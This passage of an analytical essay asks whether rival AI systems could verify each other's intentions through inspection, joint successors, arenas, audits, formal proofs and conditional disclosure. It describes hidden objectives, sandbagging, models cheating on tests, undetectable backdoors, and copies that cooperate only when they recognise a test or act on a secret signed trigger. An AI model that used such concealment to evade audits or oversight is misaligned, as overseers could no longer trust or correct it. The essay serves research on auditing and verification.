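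*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to monitor known data centers when rival countries may not trust each other's chips. A device on the cable that connects a data center to the outside world would record fingerprints of all traffic in and out, which an inspector could later compare with what the owner declared. The device would not need to look inside the processors, and a hidden copy in that data center could not communicate with the outside without leaving a record. However, someone would still have to check the records, and the device cannot monitor an undeclared building.

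Inspectors can visit the buildings they know about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible today, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Experts do not yet consider the strictest form of inspection feasible. It would combine short-notice visits, hardware attestation, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

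*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, addresses this gap by reversing the burden of proof. If the treaty's technical body decides that current methods can't show that hardware is free of banned activities, the owner must switch the hardware off, and inspectors must keep verifying that it is off. Two AI systems could adopt a similar rule for their own hardware. Confirming that a machine is off, for example by measuring its power use and heat, is easier than learning what it is computing. But the rule could leave both sides with much less usable computing power than they own, while a third party that hadn't signed would keep the use of all its own.

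### Building a successor under shared watch

A and B could avoid checking each other's code by building the joint successor that Dai proposed. Supporters of the idea describe a process along these lines:

1. A and B negotiate a design, using any means of communication.
2. They build the successor in a place that both can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. Both shut down, and the successor pursues the goals they agreed on.

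The process guards against false copies because each side can refuse anything it did not see the other put in. Once the process is complete, no party remains that could break the agreement.

Most of the danger comes before that point. If A transferred all its forces first, B could keep its own and attack. Small alternating transfers reduce the temptation, because neither side ever falls far behind. Peace saves the two sides 20 in total in the running example, so Powell's condition suggests that each step should shift what either side could win by fighting by less than 20. The last step remains awkward, since each side would like the other to shut down first. If the successor is already stronger than both by then, it can make sure that both shut down.

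Here too, A could transfer everything B knows about and shut down in public, but leave a hidden copy running with a secret reserve of weapons or money. The successor would have to be able to defeat any reserve that A or B might plausibly have kept. Either side could also exaggerate its strength beforehand to get a better share, and a side that is growing stronger could prolong the negotiations.

Critics add that the plan may be circular. To agree on shares, A and B need to know how strong each side is, but each may be unwilling to reveal its advantages except to a neutral judge that already controls enough to prevent cheating. Such a judge would closely resemble the successor they are still negotiating over.

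The more capable side could also hide a flaw in the design that the other cannot detect. Watching every step of construction helps B only if B understands what it sees. The machine that runs the successor poses the same problem, though A and B could at least choose and test its chips together.

### Submitting programs to a neutral arena

A more modest plan leaves A and B in existence. Each writes a negotiating program and submits it to an arena, a secure environment that lets the programs read each other, runs them, and announces only the result. One defender of this approach proposed it in reply to Hotz's objection. A and B would avoid the security risk of revealing their own code, and they could remain completely unreadable. Even people could take part by submitting programs that negotiate for them.

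The arena puts the program game into practice. It runs the submitted programs itself, so the program each side reads is the one that runs. Each side also has reason to submit a short, clear program, since a confusing one might not win the other's cooperation. This avoids the question of whether anyone can understand a genuine copy of a neural network. Both sides still have to trust the arena to run the programs faithfully and keep them secret, so they might require attestation from its hardware. That is a smaller task than attesting every machine that A and B own, and they could guard the arena's machines together.

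The arena cannot make anyone obey its result. A critic objected that each AI system would simply submit a program that knew nothing of the system's real aims, let it extract as many concessions as possible, and break the agreement later. The defender answered that all parties gain from reliable results, so they have reason to share whatever information would make the results reliable. The defender also argued that lying about whether one will obey is another wasteful conflict, which the parties could agree to avoid. But even if everyone benefits from reliable results, the loser of a particular case may still want to ignore the result, as in Dai's example of two countries rolling a die to avoid a war.

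Some results need no enforcement. In the dispute over a prize worth 100, A expects 50 from a war and B expects 30. If the arena gives A between 50 and 70, neither side gains by fighting. The arena is still useful in this case because it selects one settlement from the many that both sides prefer to war. If the arena gives A only 45, A expects more from fighting.

Deposits could widen the range. Suppose each side first places 15 with the arena, on top of the prize, and loses it by disobeying. A would then accept any share of at least 35, and B any share of at least 15. Deposits could also prevent the war in the earlier example, where A attacks because B is growing. Next year B could expect 60 from fighting but only 40 from keeping to a 60–40 settlement, so a deposit of more than 20 would hold it to the deal.

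These deposits work only if neither side can take them back by force. The arena could safely hold money or access to computing power if outsiders respected its control over them, but A and B might be powerful enough to seize them anyway. To defend the deposits against either side, the arena would have to be a serious military power. A and B would probably have to build it by pooling their forces, which would raise all the difficulties of building a successor.

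## What reading a neural network reveals about its future behaviour

Even if B has a true copy of A and good evidence that A is running it, B still has to work out what A will do. If A is a copy-checking program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, B can read its single condition and be certain. No method can determine what every program will do, but people and machines can prove a lot about particular programs, especially short ones written to be understood.

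If A is a neural network with 70 billion weights, B can see every weight and still not know whether A will keep a treaty. Any tendency to keep treaties would come from how billions of weights combine when A faces a particular situation, rather than from a single weight that B could look up.

### Whether AI systems would understand each other

Recent progress in AI has come mostly from training larger systems in more complex environments, without developers learning much about how general thinking works. Superhuman systems built this way could be as messy as human brains, and might understand each other no better than people do. Leskelä thinks this progress fits poorly with early writing on AI safety, which often assumed that advanced AI would have an elegant design that any similarly intelligent system could read.

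AI systems might be worse than people at judging each other's honesty. People share an evolutionary history and have strong adaptations for living in groups, where this ability is useful. Two AI systems trained by different methods would have neither advantage.

The main counter-argument is Clifton's suggestion that AI systems could build readable successors. A system that understood intelligence better than human researchers do might be able to do this, and the deals open to readable systems would give it a reason to. Clifton and Leskelä both infer that credible commitments might arrive late.

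Redesign still leaves loopholes. Before rebuilding itself, A could set up a separate device to attack B a year later, and the new A might contain no trace of the plan. If A is more capable than B, it could also hide something in the design that B wouldn't understand, as with a joint successor. Dividing A into modules would make each one easier to read, but A could still misuse a trustworthy module, for example by using one that plans deliveries to supply an invasion.

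Even without such tricks, B might learn exactly why A accepted last year's offer and still not know how A will respond to an ultimatum.

### What current methods find

Researchers have tested how well people and AI agents can uncover what a model is hiding. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. In another game that year, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

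Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and further training taught it not to confess. The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. The table gives its success rate with some of the tools:

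| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| **Talk to the model** | 35.5% |
| **Also have it continue many pieces of raw text** | 58.0% |
| **Also have it write many messages as if it were the user** | 53.2% |
| **Also force the opening words of many replies** | 51.6% |
| **Also read 50 automated test conversations** | 30.9% |
| **Also adjust its internal activity toward honesty** | 22.3% |

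The three best tools work only with text. Tools that read or change the model's internals helped with some models, but never as much as the best text-based ones. For example, sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into features that people can label. With them, the investigator detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 without them. Two of the text-based tools raised this to 15. Other models gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback, and no tool that used the internals helped to find this behavior. When the investigator had these models write the user's messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

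Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The easiest models to audit had learned their behavior from documents describing it, and the investigator succeeded on them 51.3% of the time on average across the tools. The hardest had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. The investigator succeeded on those 22.2% of the time on average, and did worse with nine of the twelve added tools than with conversation alone.

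Finding evidence was often easier than interpreting it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Models adjusted to be more honest often confessed to faults they did not have, which misled the investigator.

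Rates like these can be applied to the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma by supposing that B reads A and defects if it finds a plan to defect. If B finds 22.2% of such plans, A averages 3 × 0.778 = 2.33 from planning to defect, which is more than the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation, so inspection doesn't deter it. If B finds 51.3% of them, A averages only 1.46 and does better by being honest, as long as B wrongly accuses honest systems less than about 27% of the time. *AuditBench* doesn't measure how often auditors make that mistake, because all 56 of its models had something to hide.

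Auditing a real model could be harder than this experiment. The researchers planted each behavior with a small amount of extra training, which tends to leave clear traces, and goals that develop gradually might leave fainter ones. Auditing could also be easier with a better investigator, since Haiku 4.5 is far from the best available in late 2026. For now, an audit can establish that a model has a particular hidden behavior, but an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has none.

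### Hidden behavior that no efficient test can find

Auditors may never find some kinds of hidden behavior, even as they improve. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly adds a backdoor, a mechanism that lets anyone with a key get a loan approved by making tiny changes to the application. The company could then sell use of the backdoor to applicants.

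One method can add a backdoor to any classifier. The company adds a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount. If the signature is valid, the key holder controls the decision, and otherwise the classifier decides as before. Only the company can produce valid signatures, so the bank has no feasible way to find even one application that the altered classifier treats differently from the original. Seeing some rigged applications would not help the bank create another. The researchers also showed that these backdoors can survive further training.

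A bank that could examine the classifier's internals might notice the signature check. A second construction defeats even this kind of inspection, but only for certain simple networks that start from a layer of random numbers. The company trains the network in the standard way on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even with all the weights and training data, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered network from an unaltered one unless it can solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve.

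These simple networks have one hidden layer, far fewer than a language model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must compress the input using fixed random numbers, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor is a secret pattern that the trainer can add to any input while barely changing the output. A monitoring system with this flaw might give a weapons site almost the same reading as an empty field.

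Unlimited computing power would hardly help an inspector detect this tampering, because the altered weights follow almost the same probability distribution as untampered ones. An inspector that searched every possible input could find pairs of inputs that the network fails to distinguish, but untampered networks of this kind have such pairs too. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a benign use of the secret pattern, which is that the trainer can reveal it to prove who trained the network, since no one else can feasibly produce it.

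Another construction covers some language models, but it is far from practical, and even models without hidden behavior must contain deliberately scrambled programs. Other researchers have built cryptographic checks into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A reader of such a network sees every weight but may have no efficient way to work out what triggers the hidden behavior.

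An attacker cannot hide behavior this well through ordinary training if the secret enters only through the labels on the training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this. If training on labeled examples teaches a model to recognize a trigger, an inspector with equally many labeled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognizes it too. The attacker therefore cannot install a trigger that is too complicated for that inspector to learn.

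Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, the trigger was a value of at least 512 in a secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models recognized new triggers with 86–94% accuracy and the inspectors' models with 85–93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attackers' models memorized most of their training examples, but both sides' models did no better than chance on new lists.

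This result helps a company that fears outsiders have tampered with its training data. It is less useful to B, because A's owner controls the whole training process and can edit the weights directly. B would also need examples of the trigger, and reading the weights doesn't automatically provide them. When Kaneko's inspectors had to find examples by analyzing the altered model, they succeeded if the trigger required only a few phrases, but most attempts failed when it required ten.

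Another response is to remove backdoors without finding them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To add 300 and 500, a user could pick a random number, such as 120, ask the program for 300 + 120 and 500 − 120, and add the results. The program is never asked for 300 + 500, so a backdoor that corrupts that answer has no effect. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

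The proofs apply when the correct answers are close to certain mathematical functions, such as linear functions or polynomials. Deciding whether to honor a treaty has no known structure of this kind, so B could not clean A's treaty decisions this way.

A and B could instead prevent tampering during training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the parties generate the random numbers jointly and that the trainer prove it followed the agreed procedure. Producing the proof would take considerably more computation than the training, and this works only if both sides already trust the procedure. The method might suit two AI systems building a joint successor, since they would have to agree on a training procedure anyway.

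### Running a copy instead of reading it

B can run A's weights without understanding them. It could place copies of A in thousands of invented negotiations, reset them each time, and see whether they keep their promises. But a copy may recognize that it is being tested, which is a weakness of other tests too. Anthropic compares the problem to *King Lear*, in which the daughters know that the king is dividing his kingdom according to how much they say they love him.

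Many varied tests could still deter A. Suppose A plans to defect in the real encounter but cooperate whenever it recognizes a test. B runs 50 tests and defects if A fails any of them. If A recognizes each test with probability *t*, independently of the others, it passes all 50 with probability *t*^50, and its average payoff is 3*t*^50. This exceeds the 2 it would get from honest cooperation only if *t* is above about 99.2%. With a single test, *t* would only need to be above about 67%.

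The calculation fails if all the tests share a flaw. B might give every copy of A a plausible negotiating partner but fail to imitate the private messages A gets from its owner. A could then pass any number of tests by cooperating whenever those messages are missing. With a signature-based backdoor, A doesn't need to recognize tests at all. It cooperates until its owner sends a signed order to defect, which B cannot forge in a simulation.

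Sheshadri and colleagues list earlier experiments in which researchers built models that recognize evaluations, deliberately underperform on tests of ability, or conceal their objectives. They also cite work on adjusting a model's internal activity so that, even when it recognizes an evaluation, it acts as it would in normal use. B could combine this adjustment with simulation if it can find the internal signs of recognition. The method would not reveal a behavior that only a signed order triggers.

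### What a proof about code would guarantee

Mathematical proof avoids the problem of a network recognizing when it is being tested, because a proof also covers inputs that nobody has tested. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that formal verification shows a program meets a precise specification for every input that satisfies the stated conditions.

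In November 2026, Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify software behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe how the system works:

1. People and an AI agent write down the security properties in the proof language Lean.
2. A mathematical model specifies what each machine instruction does.
3. AI agents search for proofs that the compiled code has those properties.
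4. Lean's small core program checks every step, and the system accepts nothing that fails.

In a four-week project, the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine. The properties proved included forward secrecy, which protects old messages if a key later leaks, and post-compromise security, which restores protection after a break-in. These are the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the team checked the work by restoring two old bugs in test versions and proving that each broke one of the security properties.

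The guarantees apply to a small program that uses Signal's library for two-person conversations. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (VPNLab.io, 2026) lists what they don't cover, including the phone apps, group chats, key generation, and leaks through timing or power use. The proofs also assume that the underlying cryptography is sound. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 show that such an assumption can fail.

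A specification can be wrong too. Symbolic Software (2026) reported two errors in the mathematical specification of libcrux, a verified cryptographic library, and one in a correctness proof. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with the library's developers. A proof checker cannot catch specification errors, because code can match a specification that describes the wrong thing.

Proofs could be useful to two negotiating agents because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Suppose A's negotiating program is ordinary code. A could prove that the program never demands more than 60 units out of 100, and B could check the proof with a simple program it trusts. B wouldn't need to be as intelligent as A or to believe anything A said. However, B would have to make sure that the theorem covered everything it cared about, since a program that never demands more than 60 units might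 still demand a separate fee.

Extending such a proof to A's neural network would be much harder. *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026) gives the size of the verified Signal code as 560 kilobytes, so the agents needed about 12 lines of proof per byte. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes in a common format, or 250,000 times as much. Faster provers might overcome the difference in size, but they would still need a definition of what to prove. Although secrecy has a mathematical definition, nobody has yet defined acting in good faith in a way that could be checked against a network's weights.

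A could get around this by putting verified code between its network and the outside world. The code might block any order to launch a weapon unless B had attacked first. B could then rely on the block whatever the network's goals were, as long as every launch order had to pass through the code and the reports of an attack were genuine. This would work better for simple prohibitions than for a promise to share discoveries fairly, because keeping that promise depends on the network's judgment.

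### A more capable arbitrator

Leskelä proposes a more capable arbitrator that might be able to read both A and B if they cannot read each other. It would only report whether a party intended to keep a commitment, and would leave punishment to others. Several AI systems could build it together and watch one another for attempts to bias it. AI laboratories could also build it, or an agent that others already trusted might take on the role in return for security or resources.

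The arbitrator might need an enormous advantage over the systems it judged. Biologists have mapped the connections among the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, but after years of work they still mostly cannot explain how the network functions. A human brain has many millions of times as many neurons. The arbitrator's task is probably easier than this comparison suggests, because the arbitrator could see the exact strength of every connection in A's network and run as many copies as it liked. But A, unlike the worm, might try to hide something, which would make the task harder.

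Cryptographic backdoors are a more definite obstacle. If the arbitrator had to search through all possible keys, A could make the search about a trillion times longer by adding 40 bits to the key, so extra computing power would do little to expose a well-made backdoor. Some tampering would also leave almost no trace in the weights.

Leskelä expects an arbitrator to rely partly on other evidence, such as a system's origins, its past dealings and small inconsistencies in its behavior. Training records could show that A's owner edited the weights by hand or chose the random numbers alone. This evidence would help most if others had observed A's development from the start. Without such records, the arbitrator could refuse to certify A, but it might then have to refuse most honest systems too.

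Leskelä suggests that AI systems might need an arbitrator only until they had made most of their valuable commitments, after which they might cooperate well enough without one. That would require the early commitments to last even as the systems that made them changed.

### Whether greater ability helps the reader or the concealer

Leskelä identifies the relative difficulty of hiding and detecting intentions as a fundamental open question. The answer seems to depend on how a system hides them. With a cryptographic backdoor, a little extra work by the concealer can make detection impossible for the reader. With a trigger learned only from labeled examples, Kaneko found that the concealer and the reader needed roughly the same number of examples. Intentions that arise during ordinary training fit neither case exactly, since nobody planted them and the reader has no examples to learn from.

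*AuditBench* doesn't show how quickly investigators get better at auditing the same models, because its main results come from one investigator and one base model. Sheshadri and colleagues think that stronger agents may need less help using their tools. They released the models and the investigator, so others could measure the trend by repeating the audits with several generations of investigators.

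A better measurement would increase the capability of the hiding model and the reading model together. In each round, a new model would hide an objective by a method it chose, and an equally capable model would try to find it with full access to the weights. If the detection rate rose from one generation to the next without more false accusations, greater capability would favor the reader. The experiment would need to include honest models to count false accusations. It should also pair models from different developers, since Leskelä's argument implies that they would read each other less well than closely related models would.

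## Whether AI systems would choose to be inspected

An AI system that could prove its intentions to a rival might decide not to. Showing its internals could reveal the worst terms it would accept, a flaw others could exploit, or its owner's trade secrets. But according to an old argument in economics, refusing would probably do it little good, because others would draw conclusions from the refusal.

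### Why silence gives an agent away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose five AI agents offer to do the same job, with reliabilities of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each can prove its reliability, but clients have no other way to learn it. A client pays an agent that has proved its reliability an amount equal to that reliability, and pays any other agent the average reliability of those that stay silent.

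If nobody discloses, each agent gets 60. The best agent can get 100 by proving its reliability, so it does. Clients then know that it is not among the silent ones, whose average falls to 50, and the next agent has more reason to disclose than before:

| Agents still silent | Each gets by staying silent | The best of them gets by disclosing | The same if disclosing costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20, 40, 60, 80, 100** | 60 | 100 | 85 |
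| **20, 40, 60, 80** | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| **20, 40, 60** | 40 | 60 | 45 |
| **20, 40** | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| **20** | 20 | 20 | 5 |

If disclosure is free, only the worst agent ends up silent, and clients can work out its reliability from its silence. Economists call this unraveling. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes it as a foundational result, because the ability to disclose is often enough to remove the problems caused by private information. If it held for AI systems, nobody would have to require inspections. A strong system would prove its strength to avoid a war, and its rivals would conclude that a silent system was weak.

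### When disclosure is costly or may be impossible

The last column of the table shows what happens if each agent has to pay 15 to disclose. The agents with reliabilities of 100, 80 and 60 still gain by disclosing. The agent with a reliability of 40 would be left with 25, which is less than the 30 it gets by staying silent, so unraveling stops there. The two least reliable agents stay silent, and clients cannot tell them apart.

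Unraveling can also stop because clients are unsure whether a silent agent could have disclosed. Suppose each of the five agents has a 50% chance of being unable to prove anything, perhaps because it is a neural network that nobody can read. A silent agent may then be a good one that has no proof to offer. The agents worth 20 and 40 stay silent even when they have proof, because clients pay about 51 for a silent agent. If the chance of being unable to disclose were only 10%, clients would pay about 34, and only the agent worth 20 would choose to stay silent.

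For today's neural networks, doubt about what an inspection can prove is probably a bigger obstacle than its cost. Audits cannot yet rule out hidden behavior, so even a trustworthy system may have no conclusive evidence of its trustworthiness to disclose. An untrustworthy system could make itself hard to interpret and blame its design.

An agent may also have reason to stay silent because of what the other side would do with the information. Suppose a job is worth 100 to A, and B can do it at a cost of either 20 or 40, which A thinks are equally likely. If A offers 20, only a low-cost B accepts, so A gains 40 on average. If A offers 40, B always accepts and A gains 60. A therefore offers 40, and a low-cost B makes a profit of 20, which it would lose by revealing its cost.

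Now suppose B can prove its costs. A might take silence to mean that B's costs are low and offer a silent B only 20. A high-cost B would then have to disclose to be offered 40, and neither type would make any profit, so B would be worse off than if it could not prove anything. It would also be stable for A to keep offering 40 to everyone. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations like this one, in which the party that learns the information uses it to leave the other with as little as possible. It finds that the ability to disclose makes the informed party, here B, worse off in some equilibria, so the effect of giving someone hard evidence is difficult to predict. It also finds that the informed party would gain essentially nothing from being able to commit beforehand to a rule for what it reveals.

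### Information that comes in a bundle

Unraveling works in the first example because all five agents want clients to think they are more reliable than they are. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) cites a later result that guarantees full unraveling if no chain of agents, each wanting to be mistaken for the next, leads back to its start. A hidden weak point breaks this condition because a country whose weak point is in the north wants its enemy to mistake it for one whose weak point is in the south, and vice versa. Neither country would benefit from disclosing where its weak point is.

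DiGiovanni and Clifton add such a weak point to the standard story of a war caused by hidden strength. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, for example, B wins a war with probability 0.4 if it is strong and 0.2 if weak, and war reduces each side's payoff by 10. A thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B is strong, so it offers 10, which only a weak B accepts.

B also has a weak point in one of two places, which A considers equally likely. Suppose that a sneak attack on the right place gains A 5 and costs B 15, while an attack on the wrong place costs A 8. A would lose 1.5 on average by guessing, so it does not attack. B could let A's inspectors assess its army, but they would also discover the weak point. A strong B has these choices:

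| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| **B refuses inspection, A offers 10, and they fight** | 50 | 30 |
| **B accepts inspection without conditions** | 75 | 15 |
| **B accepts inspection after A binds itself to offer 40 and not to attack the weak point** | 60 | 40 |

If the inspection has no conditions, A uses what it learns first to offer B 30, the least that a strong B will accept, and then to attack B's weak point. B would get more by going to war, so it refuses the inspection. If conditions bind A before it inspects B, both sides do better than in a war.

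A's promise has to cover both uses of the information, in setting the offer and in attacking. If A bound itself only to the offer, B would get 40 − 15 = 25, less than the 30 it expects from fighting. If A promised only not to attack, B would get 30, the same as from fighting, and would gain nothing by letting the inspectors in.

Strong countries with a weak point refuse inspection, so A cannot treat a refusal as evidence of weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect similar problems between AI systems. If a system can prove its intentions only by handing over its source code, or all the weights of a network whose parts are not cleanly separated, it risks exposing information that others could exploit. They also cite an economic model in which a firm stays silent to protect a secret technology, so its competitors never learn other facts that would have helped everyone.

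Separating the two kinds of information would solve the problem in this example. If B could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, it would lose nothing by doing so, and A would again take silence as a sign of weakness. An AI system might do this with a modular design that lets others examine its strategy but not its private data.

Separation fails when the same fact would both prove a side's strength and expose its weakness. In another of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, a village's warriors are camped somewhere on a mountain, and warriors at higher altitudes are stronger. An attacker wants its paratroopers to land near the warriors, while the village wants the paratroopers to land high up, far from its houses. The village can reveal any part of the truth about where its warriors are. If it reveals nothing, the attacker aims for an altitude of about 0.38 on a scale from 0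 to 1. A village whose warriors are lower than that stays silent, because the truth would bring the paratroopers closer to its houses. About 62% of possible villages stay silent for this reason, and all of them end up fighting, although both sides would sometimes have preferred a settlement.

### Disclosing only to a party that is bound

Conditional disclosure means revealing private information only to a party that is bound to use it in an agreed way. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each agent submits a device with two functions. One determines what the agent does, and the other determines whether the agent reveals its private information to each of the others. Both functions can depend on the devices the others submitted, which keeps the agents from waiting for one another to disclose first, as in the work of Kalai and colleagues.

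Their folk theorem states which payoffs such agents can reach in equilibrium. A set of payoffs qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- The agents could produce it by some joint plan, which may use a lottery and may depend on everyone's private information.
- Each agent, knowing only its own private information, expects at least as much as it could get if the others were trying to hold its payoff down.

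A set of payoffs is an equilibrium outcome if and only if it meets both conditions. These outcomes include efficient ones, in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

The proof constructs devices that each reveal their owner's information to every agent that submitted the expected device and hide it from any agent that did not. If all the devices are as expected, the agents learn one another's information and carry out the plan. If one agent submits a different device, the others still share their information and use it to punish that agent, which has to respond without knowing what they know. By the second condition, the agent cannot expect to gain from this. For the converse, if an outcome gave some agent less than it could secure for itself, that agent would submit a device that secured the higher payoff, so the outcome would not be an equilibrium.

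In earlier work by the economist Françoise Forges, agents could make conditional commitments but could not prove their private information. An outcome therefore also had to be incentive compatible, meaning nobody could gain by lying about what they knew. The settlement in the weak-point example fails this test, because a weak B would claim to be strong and collect 40. If B has to prove its strength, it cannot tell this lie, and the settlement can hold. In another earlier model, devices revealed information to everyone unconditionally. A cheat could then exploit the agents meant to punish it, so fewer outcomes were stable.

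The next table gives DiGiovanni and Clifton's sufficient conditions for reaching a payoff that meets the theorem's two requirements. In every case, the agents can also make conditional commitments about their actions.

| | Can reveal only everything or nothing | Can also reveal part |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure can depend on the other side's commitments** | No further condition | No further condition |
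| **Disclosure is unconditional** | Everything comes out through unraveling, or nobody would gain by lying | Everything comes out through unraveling, or nobody would gain by lying about what remains hidden |

Conditional disclosure can help even when there is no weak point to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss a contest in which two firms spend money to compete for a prize. The higher spender wins, and neither firm gets its money back. Suppose each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only that firm knows it. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value, even though it could do so for free. A firm that values the prize at 80 spends 32, wins 80% of the time, and gains 32 on average. If the firms could disclose conditionally, they could compare values and agree that the firm with the lower value would spend nothing and the other would spend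 a token amount. The firm that values the prize at 80 would then gain almost 64 on average.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not determine whether A and B will reach a settlement, or which one. Suppose that, before the inspection, A binds itself to give B a share equal to B's chance of winning, so a strong B gets 40 and a weak B gets 20. A then averages 75, less than the 80 it expects from offering B 10 regardless of its strength and sometimes fighting. A would accept these terms only if B's device would otherwise fight whatever A offered, leaving A with 65. If A instead promised 40 to a strong B and 10 to a weak one, it would average 82.5, so it would have its own reason to want the inspection.

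Clifton concludes that agents that fail to disclose conditionally must be unable to, since an efficient equilibrium is always available to agents that can. This seems too strong, because two agents could insist on different terms for an inspection, just as they can make incompatible demands over a prize.

The devices in the theorem cooperate only with the exact devices they expect, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also design a program that is less rigid. It extends Oesterheld's simulation-based programs and works roughly like this:

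1. It runs the other program to see whether that program would reveal its private information.
2. If so, it checks whether the other program would also carry out its part of the plan.
3. If both answers are yes, it discloses and carries out its own part. Otherwise, it punishes the other side.
4. With a small probability, it skips these checks and cooperates, as Oesterheld's programs do.

All the programs use a shared random signal to decide when to skip the checks. They cannot tell how many layers of simulation they are in, so they cannot cooperate only when simulated. Skipping the checks lets a program gain slightly by cheating. If the probability of skipping is 1% and the largest payoff in the game is 100, it can gain at most about 2.

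Letting another agent read such a program could also reveal the private information the program is supposed to protect, because that information may be in the code. Clifton's proposal to let copies of the agents inspect each other would help, and DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest confining the copies to a secure box. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything that another agent's device had refused to reveal.

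All of this assumes that agents cannot disclose anything false, that each side can read the other's commitments, and that those commitments are binding. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions have these abilities to the necessary degree. They add that developers may have to coordinate in advance so that their agents can understand one another's commitments. The theorem therefore describes the best that agents could achieve with nearly perfect inspection and commitment. It does not estimate how much conflict imperfect versions would prevent.

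### Pressure on systems that stay opaque

The agents in the first example can choose whether to disclose, but not all of them benefit from having the choice. Suppose again that disclosure costs 15. The agent with a reliability of 60 pays this and is left with 45, although it would have received 60 if everyone had stayed silent. It discloses because the two better agents have already done so, which reduces what it would receive by staying silent. Altogether, the five agents are left with 255 instead of 300. The disclosures would make up for this loss only if they were worth at least 45 to clients, for example by helping them give the hardest jobs to the best agents.

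Clients' expectations can increase the pressure to disclose. When the agents start from general silence, the one with a reliability of 40 does not disclose, because it receives 30 by staying silent. But if clients already expect it to disclose, they will assume that any silent agent has a reliability of 20. It then does better to disclose, which leaves it with 25 after the cost of 15. Both outcomes are stable, but the two least reliable agents prefer the one in which they both stay silent. A custom of disclosing could therefore persist among AI systems even if some of them would have been better off had it never begun.

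The agents could try to resist by agreeing not to disclose. Each would then get 60, but the two best agents would gain by breaking the agreement, even after paying 15. The agreement would hold only if the others could punish them or if all five had bound themselves before learning how reliable they were.

The pressure is greatest on trustworthy systems that cannot prove they are trustworthy. In the example where some agents are unable to disclose, an unreadable agent with a reliability of 100 is paid about 51 when half of all agents are unreadable and about 34 when one in ten is. As the unreadable share approaches zero, its payment approaches 20, the same as the worst agent's. Better inspection tools could therefore harm the honest systems they do not work on. Those systems might have to accept being rebuilt in a more readable form, which would be voluntary only in the sense that nobody had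 ordered it.

If inspection would reveal other information along with strength, strong systems have a good reason to refuse it, which relieves some of the pressure to accept. Conditional disclosure removes that reason by letting a strong B show its strength safely, so A can take a refusal as a sign of weakness. As in the earlier example of hidden strength, this makes a weak B worse off if strong countries are common.

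### Who makes the choice

These models treat each player as a single decision-maker. For an AI system, the choice of whether to allow inspection could lie with the system, its developer or a government, and they may want different things. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect AI agents to make strategic decisions on behalf of people, but those people may keep this decision for themselves because they own the weights and code.

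If the developer decides whether to allow an inspection, a refusal is weaker evidence about the AI system than if the system decides. The developer may be protecting commercial secrets and have no idea whether the system would keep a treaty. Rivals that treated the refusal as proof of hostile aims would often be wrong. A developer might also agree to an inspection that the system would have refused, such as a search for goals it was hiding from the developer too.

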